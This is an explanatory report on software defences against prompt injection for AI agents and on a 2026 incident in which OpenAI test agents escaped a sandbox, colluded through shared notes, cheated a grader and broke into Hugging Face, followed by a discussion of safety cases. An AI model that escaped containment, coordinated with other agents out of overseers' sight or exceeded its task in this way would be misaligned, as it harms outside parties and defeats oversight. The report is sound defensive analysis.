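| The same | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 (71%) | 4 of 382 |

*SecureClaw* (2026) reports an even lower completion rate for an adapted version, which finished 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks and let through none of 629 attacks.

In the banking rows, turning the policies off let through 5 attacks in 622, or 0.8 percent, and nearly doubled the number of tasks finished. Garby and colleagues explain that so few got through because, in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needs a tool that the plan would never call. Keeping the planner away from outside text is therefore normally enough. These results don't justify leaving the policies off in the shop, because the benchmark's attacks are fixed texts and most of them ask for a new action. An attacker who knew how CaMeL works would target the values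 instead, as with the false card number in the refund example. With only 16 banking tasks, the completion rates are also uncertain by more than 20 percentage points either way.

Many of the tasks the policies block are harmless. In the test by Nikolaou and colleagues, which included no attacks, CaMeL blocked at least 17 of the 97 plans.

The extra computing is a smaller problem. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen and found that it used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. If a refund request normally costs the shop two cents, that ratio would add about $35 a month for 2,000 requests. Handling blocked refunds would cost more, since staff would have 100 extra cases a month if 5 percent of customers asked for their money on a different card.

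### Other designs and how they compare

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues set out six design patterns, of which CaMeL's is the most elaborate. All six follow the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger a consequential action. In the simplest pattern, the model only translates a request into one of a few fixed actions and never sees the results. Another pattern sends each document to a separate model that may return only a constrained answer, such as yes or no, so a malicious document can affect only its own answer. The ten case studies are worked designs with no measurements. For a customer service chatbot, the paper recommends either limiting the model to a fixed list of actions or removing the customer's message before the model writes its reply.

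In FIDES, Costa and colleagues' system, the planner chooses one step at a time instead of writing the whole plan in advance, and the software stores untrusted results in variables the planner can't read. If the next step depends on a hidden value, a quarantined model can answer a question about it in a restricted format. The answer's label also records the format, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes or no where it would reject untrusted free text. The refund agent needs this kind of exception so that a customer's complaint can determine whether the shop pays, but not how much or to whom.

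With GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, an ordinary agent had 152 genuine injections in the AgentDojo test. FIDES had 21 without its policy checks and none with them. With the checks on, its completion rates ranged from 41 percent in travel to 59 percent in the workspace, against 70 and 75 percent for the ordinary agent with no checks. The gap was wider in banking, at 52.5 percent against 98.8. Choosing steps one at a time can also use many more tokens. When Foerster and colleagues adapted FIDES to computer use, it used 29.6 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, because the planner reread the whole history at every step.

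*Progent* (2025) restricts which tools an agent may call and with which arguments, without tracking where data came from. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* quotes its revised results on AgentDojo, where attack success fell from 39.9 to 1.0 percent, while completion of ordinary tasks fell only from 79.4 to 76.3 percent. That is a much better trade-off for most businesses, but the safety claim behind it is weaker. Progent can use a language model to write its restrictions for each task, and one of its prompts has the model decide whether to update them based on the result of a tool call, which an attacker may have written. A shop that wanted an enforcement claim from Progent would have to write fixed restrictions by hand.

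Meta's rule is a design guideline that an agent should have at most two of three properties within one session: it processes untrusted input, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it changes things or communicates externally. An agent that needs all three requires human approval or another reliable check. The refund agent has all three. The shop could remove the first by accepting refund requests only through a form with fixed choices, which most customers would hardly notice.

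Two systems from 2026 have a better claim to be called stronger than CaMeL. One is RANDORI, an agent that Garby and colleagues wrote in a small programming language they designed. They used a proof checker to prove that the language's data-tracking labels can't fail in the ways they had found in CaMeL. The agent rehearses its plan in a simulated world, so planning errors can't carry an attacker's text into the real run. With GPT-5.2, it finished 75 percent of the banking tasks, twice CaMeL's rate with policies on. Across three models, attacks succeeded in only 2 of 1,296 attacked runs, both in the case where the agent pays as a document instructs.

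RANDORI finishes more tasks partly because its planner may "endorse" a value, declaring in advance that the program will treat it as trusted despite its origin. Without endorsement, one model's completion rate fell from 75 to 62.5 percent. Each endorsement weakens the protection, but it appears in the program as an explicit line that an auditor can find. TACIT, the system in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), relies on an existing programming language's type checker and doesn't use separate planning and reading models. It blocked every injection except one quoted hotel review, and its completion rates were comparable to CaMeL's.

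### What the claim leaves out

Harmful text can pass through all of these systems. The quarantined model may include a false statement in a summary, and no label records whether a sentence is true. In Tallam and Miller's example, a document contains a line telling the reader to forward the file to an outside address. The agent can't act on the line, but its summary may repeat it to a person who can. In the refund shop, that person is the employee who relies partly on the agent's summary to decide refunds above $100. The shop can send customers fixed templates, and it should show the employee which sentences came from the customer.

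An attacker can also misuse actions that the plan allows. Foerster and colleagues call one version "branch steering". They put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The agent's plan included a step for closing cookie notices, so it clicked on the fake one and went to the attacker's site. Cross-checks by a second model didn't reliably catch this. The false delivery note works the same way, and so does a customer who lies about a cracked kettle. CaMeL limits such a customer to the refund for their own order, which is about the same protection the shop had when clerks read the e-mails.

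CaMeL's policies check one tool call at a time, so they can miss a harmful sequence of calls. CaMeLoT, a system by Nikolaou and colleagues, also checks the whole plan before anything runs. Like contracts over tool calls, it can require, for example, that an approval come before a payment. In a test designed to show the difference, CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans for a security team's agent, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one.

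Somebody also has to write the policies and keep them up to date. The refund agent needs rules for three or four tools, but Tallam and Miller warn that a large company with hundreds of connected services will end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules that nobody audits. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues show how easily a rule can be too loose. Even if an assistant may only search for files and move them, a planted instruction could have it find sensitive files and move them to a public drive.

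Most of these designs rely on a person to decide when a policy blocks something useful, and people may get tired and stop checking carefully. Suppose that 4 of the shop's 100 blocked refunds a month are fraudulent. If an employee approves everything, all four go through and the policy has only delayed them. Meta lists users blindly confirming warnings as one of the ways its own rule can fail. The shop can do better by replacing the employee's judgement with a set check. For a new card, the employee could phone the customer on the number in the account, which doesn't depend on how convincing the e-mail is.

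### Changing the model

Replacing the quarantined model should not affect the security claim, because the argument already assumes that the attacker controls that model. The reruns are consistent with this, since CaMeL with policies on blocked every completed attack under both models that Garby and colleagues tried. No attack succeeded in *SecureClaw*'s run either.

Benchmark attacks test such a claim only indirectly, however, because a strong model may ignore the planted text, which leaves the enforcement untested. *Bounded Agents* (2026) uses a better method, in which the testers insert the attacker's tool call themselves after the agent's first legitimate one, as though the attacker fully controlled the model. If the software blocks that call, it should do so for any model. An integrator could run this test on its own product in an afternoon, without clever attacks or the provider's help.

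CaMeL, however, trusts the planner, including any value that the planner writes directly into the program. If a new planner model misreads the refund policy or makes up a card number, the interpreter will carry out the mistake. CaMeL would also trust a planner that behaved like Claude Mythos 5, which attacked an outsider without anyone planting an instruction. The claim that still holds after a change of model therefore covers only text from outside, and the shop needs behavioural evidence about whichever model writes its plans. The claim also assumes that no model can break the interpreter or the computer it runs on.

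Usefulness doesn't carry over nearly as well. When *MetaPermit* (2026) ran CaMeL with MiniMax-M2.7, very few attacks succeeded, mostly because the agent did very little. In 5,581 attacked runs the agent was secure but didn't finish the user's task, and in 84 percent of those it made at most two tool calls. The planner often failed to write a complete program. Better planners help. FIDES finished 41 percent of travel tasks with GPT-4o and 68 percent with o1, a later OpenAI reasoning model. An integrator who changes models should expect to keep the protection but to have to measure the completion rate again.

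### Whether useful agents can live with the restrictions

Whether an agent can complete a task under CaMeL depends mostly on whether it can know its steps in advance. Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks this way. Only 5 percent of the workspace tasks require the planner to see outside data before it can choose its next action, but about 44 percent of the banking tasks do, for instance when a user asks the agent to follow the instructions in a file. An agent designed to keep outside text away from its planner has to either refuse such a task or trust the file.

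This approach is even harder to apply to agents that operate a screen. A plan for a typical AgentDojo task needs about 5 tool calls, while Foerster and colleagues' plans for computer use averaged 41. Roughly half of each plan consisted of fallbacks that never ran. Their approach kept up to 57 percent of a leading model's performance, counting a task as done if any of five attempts succeeded. Policies are also difficult to write for such an agent, because a click at a given point on the screen could do anything from closing a window to sending money.

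Beurer-Kellner and colleagues conclude that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they rely on the current kind of language model, but that agents built for a single application can. Better planners have since raised completion rates, but some tasks still require the agent to follow instructions in untrusted documents, and better planning will not make those tasks safe.

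The refund agent is close to the best case. It does the same job 2,000 times a month, so the contractor doesn't need a model to write a new plan for each e-mail. A programmer can write the five-line plan once, have a colleague review it, and reuse it. The shop then no longer has to trust a planner, and the only language model left is the quarantined one, which the shop can replace at any time. However, the shop gives up the flexibility that made an agent attractive, since a customer with an unusual request will have to wait for a person.

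## OpenAI's 2026 containment failure: when restrictions depend on what the model can do

CaMeL's guarantee holds for any quarantined model that can't break the interpreter or the computer it runs on. Every safety argument based on restrictions outside the model similarly assumes that the model can't break them. That assumption seems safe for a model that only sorts refund e-mails, but it failed for OpenAI models under test in July 2026. They got out of an environment that the company had built to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

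### The case for outside restrictions

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes two lines of defence against a model that behaves in ways its developers did not intend. Model-level measures, such as better training and oversight, are meant to produce a model that behaves well. System-level measures, such as access controls and monitoring, limit the harm if it doesn't.

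The second line suits a modular safety case because it seems independent of the first. If a sandbox contains the model no matter what the model tries, the containment module doesn't have to mention the model, and engineers can replace the model without revisiting that module.

However, a sandbox is software, like the shop's refund limit, and a capable enough model might get around it. A sandbox that held last year's model may not hold this year's, even if nobody has changed the sandbox. The containment module therefore needs an assumption about how good the model is at finding flaws, though it doesn't need one about its goals.

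### The test and its missing safeguards

Most of what outsiders know about the incident comes from OpenAI, although the security firm CrowdStrike helped check the key findings, and METR and Redwood Research investigated the models' behaviour separately. In its technical report, OpenAI says the models were taking ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. In each of the evaluation's 898 tasks, an agent must break a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text.

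OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it ran the evaluation without the filters that block hacking in its products. One of the two models was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other, a research model of similar size, did most of the damage. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never meant to release it.

Isolation was supposed to make up for the missing safeguards. The agents had no direct internet access, and agents on different tasks were meant to work alone. They sometimes needed to install software, so OpenAI let them use an internal package service that fetched it from the internet. All the agents used the same credentials to access this service.

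The agents' instructions were to solve the tasks. Nobody told them to leave the sandbox, contact one another or attack a company. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93 percent of the tasks agents later discussed with one another came from those 198.

### From a note to a break-in

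| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, one left a note in the package service asking others for a missing file | – |
| 26 May | Some reached the internet through the service | Around this time, an internal team saw the notes and some forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Some took administrator control of the service during an ExploitGym run | A security tool raised an alert; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
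| 4–6 July | Their heavy use put the service out of action | Security staff found the takeover, closed the known route and revoked credentials |
| 7–8 July | They found new ways to leave notes and get online | Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 10–13 July | They used credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed in public, along with unknown software flaws, to break into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not notice |
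| 16–21 July | They took control of an OpenAI research cluster on 19 July | An alert on 19 July started an investigation; OpenAI linked it to Hugging Face on 20 July and announced this a day later |

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

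Some of the agents recognized that they had gone too far. One paused after reasoning that its task did not extend to Hugging Face's real systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorization. Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data, but they couldn't prevent the rest from continuing.

The break-in didn't improve the scores. Most of the agents had already obtained the hidden text by cheating. They kept looking for a proper solution because they had read the benchmark's public code and believed the grader would also check how they had found the text. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this.

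### The assumption that failed in each module

As far as OpenAI's accounts show, it had not written a modular safety case for these evaluations, so the modules and assumptions below are a reconstruction.

| Module | Assumption | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Testers can safely remove the filters because the sandbox will hold | The sandbox did not hold |
| Alignment training | An agent that can't finish its task stops or reports back | Training had sometimes rewarded cheating and probing, and the agents rarely gave up |
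| Containment | Agents without direct internet access stay isolated and work alone | They exploited the package service and pooled what they found |
| Monitoring | Internal use and major training runs carry the most risk | The break-in came from evaluations that the reasoning monitors did not cover |
| Incident response | The person who gets an alert knows enough to judge it | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the notes or understand what they meant |

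The gap in monitoring reflected OpenAI's priorities. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had focused its monitors on internal deployments and major training runs, where capable models had access to tools and sensitive systems. An isolated evaluation presumably seemed safer. But OpenAI could have monitored the evaluation without compromising the test, because a monitor that only observes and raises alerts doesn't limit what the model can do.

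OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate probably overstates how well the monitors would do in the next incident, because OpenAI used hindsight from this one to improve the monitors in its review. They may do less well with behaviour nobody has seen before.

Three of the assumptions form a circle. OpenAI removed the filters because it trusted the sandbox. It had designed the sandbox for the threat as it then understood it. To find out how much better the new models were, it had to run the evaluation. If C(m) is the hacking ability of model m, and K is the greatest ability that testers have shown the sandbox can hold, the containment guarantee is

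C(m) ≤ K ⇒ the model stays inside.

But measuring C(m) requires running the model inside the sandbox, which is safe only if C(m) ≤ K already holds. When modules depend on each other in this way, each can look sound to the team that owns it.

The sandbox, the network controls and the package service were separate barriers, but they had a common cause of failure, because an agent that is good at finding software flaws threatens all three. OpenAI concludes that each security goal needs several independent controls.

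None of this shows that a customer's refund agent would do the same. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its production harness and standing instructions could cut the models' tendency to attack outside systems during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. However, OpenAI measured that reduction with its own scaffold, and the shop's contractor wrote a different one. Even if the same reduction applied there, it couldn't be written into a contract without a starting rate.

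### The pauses and the price of monitoring

OpenAI stopped all work with the research model on 25 July. In its August post on pacing, it said it had also paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for its results on tasks) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones.

The new monitoring covers all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators that use more compute. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern. If the alert is among the most serious and staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they should pause the work. That is far better than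 the three weeks between the June alert and the shutdown, but an agent could still copy a lot of data in an hour.

OpenAI says its monitors use roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the models they monitor. That is about twenty times the share that Anthropic reports for its newest misuse filter, although OpenAI's monitoring task is harder because it involves following whole sequences of actions. This overhead gives every research team a reason to argue that its own work is low-risk, and the July evaluations show how such an argument can go wrong.

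On 7 August, OpenAI judged that Astra might have reached the Critical level. It reserves its strictest security for anything involving Astra and for cyber-related work. This is close to a validity condition based on capability, because a more capable model triggers stricter controls. Since 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has similarly required safeguards during development for any model that reaches Critical, even one the company never plans to release. No model had that rating in July, so the rule did not help then, and the tests that could justify the rating are the ones that most need containment.

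After the August pause, OpenAI again paused training of its latest models, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026). The Chinese news report, published on 29 September, said the new pause followed more reports of agents gaining access to sensitive areas and behaving unexpectedly.

### The September guidelines

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It describes matching the rigor of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power as an aspiration for now. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the guidelines divide the technical argument into three parts.

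- Alignment training should make bad behaviour less likely. Developers review the training data, repair broken tasks so that cheating doesn't pay, and track whether the model changes its behaviour when it recognizes a test.
- Containment covers the sandbox and the infrastructure around it. Developers protect both in several layers, keep attacking them to find flaws, and store records of what agents did in a form that nobody can alter.
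- Monitoring should miss few cases of the kinds of misbehaviour that developers already know about. Important alerts have a response deadline.

The guidelines also add checks on the people who write the argument. A colleague looks for flaws in the safety case and makes a separate estimate of the risk in a dissent report, which the training team has to answer. Senior reviewers, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, then examine the case, and any of them can veto the run. Executives responsible for a run answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges an important alert by the deadline, the run pauses automatically.

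The automatic pause would not have stopped the run on 27 June, because staff responded to the alert, investigated it and let the run continue. The August rule would have been more useful if the alert had counted as serious enough, since nobody could have shown that it was a false alarm. A veto helps only if the reviewers know what is happening, and the observation from late May had not reached the people leading the response. The dissent report might have helped more, because a sceptical colleague with a list of the safeguards could have asked why evaluations of hacking skill had no reasoning monitors.

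卜 mentions the most relevant rule only briefly. Developers need a plan to pause every affected training run at once if they discover something that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw. In early July, OpenAI found that agents had taken over the package service. It closed the flaw, told the software's maker, and restarted cyber evaluations on 7 July. Within about a day, agents had found another way out. The takeover had shown that the models could find flaws nobody knew about, and closing one flaw did not remove that ability.

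In 卜's account, each part has its own tasks, but no conditions link the parts. A team could complete every task without stating how capable a model it used to test the sandbox, or whether the monitors can catch what the sandbox might let through. The rule about invalidating discoveries comes closest to such a condition, but a more capable model invalidates a containment argument as surely as a new flaw does, even if nobody discovers anything. The requirement is also attached to training runs, whereas the break-in came from evaluations.

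### Different safeguards at different stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, arranges the safeguards by stage. Research relies on containment, internal deployment on alignment tests and close monitoring, and external deployment on protection against misuse and misalignment at scale. This order makes sense because a model in training may still be learning to behave well. It also means that developers depend most on containment during research, when they know the least about the model.

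According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI now trains models in an environment with no internet connection. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the work stops automatically. OpenAI can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The automatic stop is more important than the 35-second halt, because the delay in the summer came before anyone gave the order, and halting the model faster after that would have saved little time.

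Repairing the package service is enough only if the model can't find another flaw in it. Working offline makes most such flaws irrelevant, so the guarantee depends less on the model's ability, though it still does to some extent. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that later testing found further gaps in the hardened isolation.

### The missing contract

In July, the people who build the sandbox had no contract with the people who run models in it. The example below uses invented numbers to show what such a contract could look like.

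| Entry | What the containment team writes | What it would have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | No agent reaches the internet or leaves anything that an agent on another task can read | Would have made the first note a breach |
| Assumption: ability | The model, with filters off and working in a group, scores no more than 60 on a named hacking test | Would have required a check before each new model entered |
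| Assumption: effort | At most 100 million tokens per attempt | Agents with larger reasoning budgets joined in more often |
| Assumption: monitoring | Reasoning monitors cover every run and can stop it | Would have ruled out unmonitored evaluations |
| Confidence | No escape in 52,000 attempts by the strongest model available | Would have shown how strong a model the team had used |
| Validity conditions | This list of services, with no new software | A change to any service would restart the tests |
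| Withdrawal | The guarantee lapses after any breach, or when a model scores above 60 | Would have kept evaluations closed on 7 July |
| Notice | Anyone who sees a breach tells the containment, monitoring and training leads the same day | Would have passed on the observation from late May |

The 52,000 figure comes from the number of tasks. Suppose each run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out, independent of the others. A single pass through 898 tasks then has a 59 percent chance of at least one escape, because 1 − 0.999⁸⁹⁸ ≈ 0.59. Keeping that chance below 5 percent requires a rate per run under about 1 in 17,500, and testers need roughly 52,000 escape attempts, all unsuccessful, to show this with 95 percent confidence. The calculation understates the risk when agents share information, since one agent's discovery can free all the others. Attempts by a weaker model don't count towards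 the total.

The ability assumption seems to bring the circle back, since somebody has to measure the new model before letting it in. Developers can get round this by moving in small steps. They test a version of the model partway through training, assume a limit Δ on how much it can gain before the next check, and go ahead only if

C(last version) + Δ ≤ K.

If a sandbox is adequate for models that score up to 60, and the largest expected gain before the next check is 10 points, a version that scores 45 can continue because it should reach no more than 55, but a version that scores 55 could reach 65 and has to wait for a better sandbox. OpenAI's decision to hold its largest run while it studied smaller ones follows a similar idea.

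The weak point is Δ, which is a forecast. A margin based on earlier gains could easily have been too small for the jump between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on AISI's hardest cyber range. Frequent checks reduce this risk but take time and money, and a model that can underperform undetected could make C(m) look lower than it is.

The monitoring assumption may also weaken as models improve. The AI Downside's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Calls Its AI ‘An Alien Mind’* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, described the reliability of monitoring a model's written reasoning as "progressively diminishing" in an essay, partly because models are getting better at manipulating that reasoning. A contract for the monitors therefore needs its own limit on capability, and the containment team shouldn't assume it will match their own.

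The refund shop can use a much smaller version of this contract. Its contractor tested the $100 limit with one model, so the shop should repeat the test when the model version changes, even if the limit hasn't. The shop could also ask its payment company to enforce the limit. The agent's computer would then have no access to the code that enforces it, so a more capable model would have fewer ways to get around the limit.

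### Whether safety cases should set the pace

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, opposes using safety cases to decide how fast AI development should go. Under the scheme Westover criticizes, a company has to convince outside auditors that a model won't cause harm or escape human control before deploying it. If the auditors aren't convinced, development halts until the company has dealt with their concerns.

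One objection is that this intervenes too late. Thieves may steal a company's methods long before it deploys anything dangerous, and a company that waits until the last moment to stop may find stopping harder than it expected. The objection applies less to OpenAI's guidelines, which ask for a safety case before training continues. It still has some force, because a safety case for one training run isn't designed to judge whether the whole field is moving too quickly.

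The other main objection applies to the guidelines as a whole. Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Reviewers would have to rely on unprincipled judgement while under heavy pressure to let the work continue, and companies would carry on much as before, "but now with a stamp of approval". The contract above has this weakness because Δ and the choice of hacking test are both judgements, even though anybody can check the arithmetic behind the 52,000 attempts. OpenAI's reviewers are also executives of the company that each delay hurts, so they need a good deal of independence to use a veto.

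The argument for requiring safety cases anyway starts from a modest demand. Buhl and colleagues argued in 2024 that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough. In the summer of 2026, even a short explanation would have exposed a problem at OpenAI. The company would have had to write that its evaluations had no reasoning monitors because the sandbox would contain the model, and then say what kind of model it expected the sandbox to contain. A reviewer could have seen that this expectation was out of date without a mature science of risk.

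Westover's objection applies much more strongly to using safety cases to approve work than to using them to stop it. Nobody can yet properly justify the judgement that a model is safe, but people can mostly tell from logs whether an agent has reached the internet or a model has exceeded the tested score. A regulator could require companies to write down such limits and stop when one is crossed, without treating a completed safety case as proof of safety. Companies would still be under pressure to set loose limits, but outsiders could at least see what those limits were.

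Westover prefers rules that need no judgement about a particular model, such as a cap on the computing power that companies spend on AI research, or a ban on using models less than six months old for that research. These rules are harder to argue around and could start sooner, but they are also blunt. The research model was about the size of a model that OpenAI had already released, and differed in its training in persistence and teamwork. A ban on using new models for research might not cover a test of a new model's hacking skill. The two approaches can work together, since slower progress would give containment teams more time between models.

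Westover also warns that if a bad result can halt development, companies have a reason to run fewer tests that might produce one, such as cyber evaluations. Any rule that makes a company stop after a breach would therefore also have to specify which tests the company must run. Westover's warning deserves more attention from people who favour safety cases.

A company that stops alone also risks falling behind its competitors. In *An Alien Mind*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes Pachocki as saying that OpenAI will hold back on its own if necessary, but that enforcing formal safety bars takes wider measures, including international coordination. By the start of December, OpenAI had proposed shared thresholds at which every leading developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going further. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable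 AI* (2026), the proposal leaves open where the first threshold should be and how a developer would pass it. Westover expects such standards to be very hard to write down.
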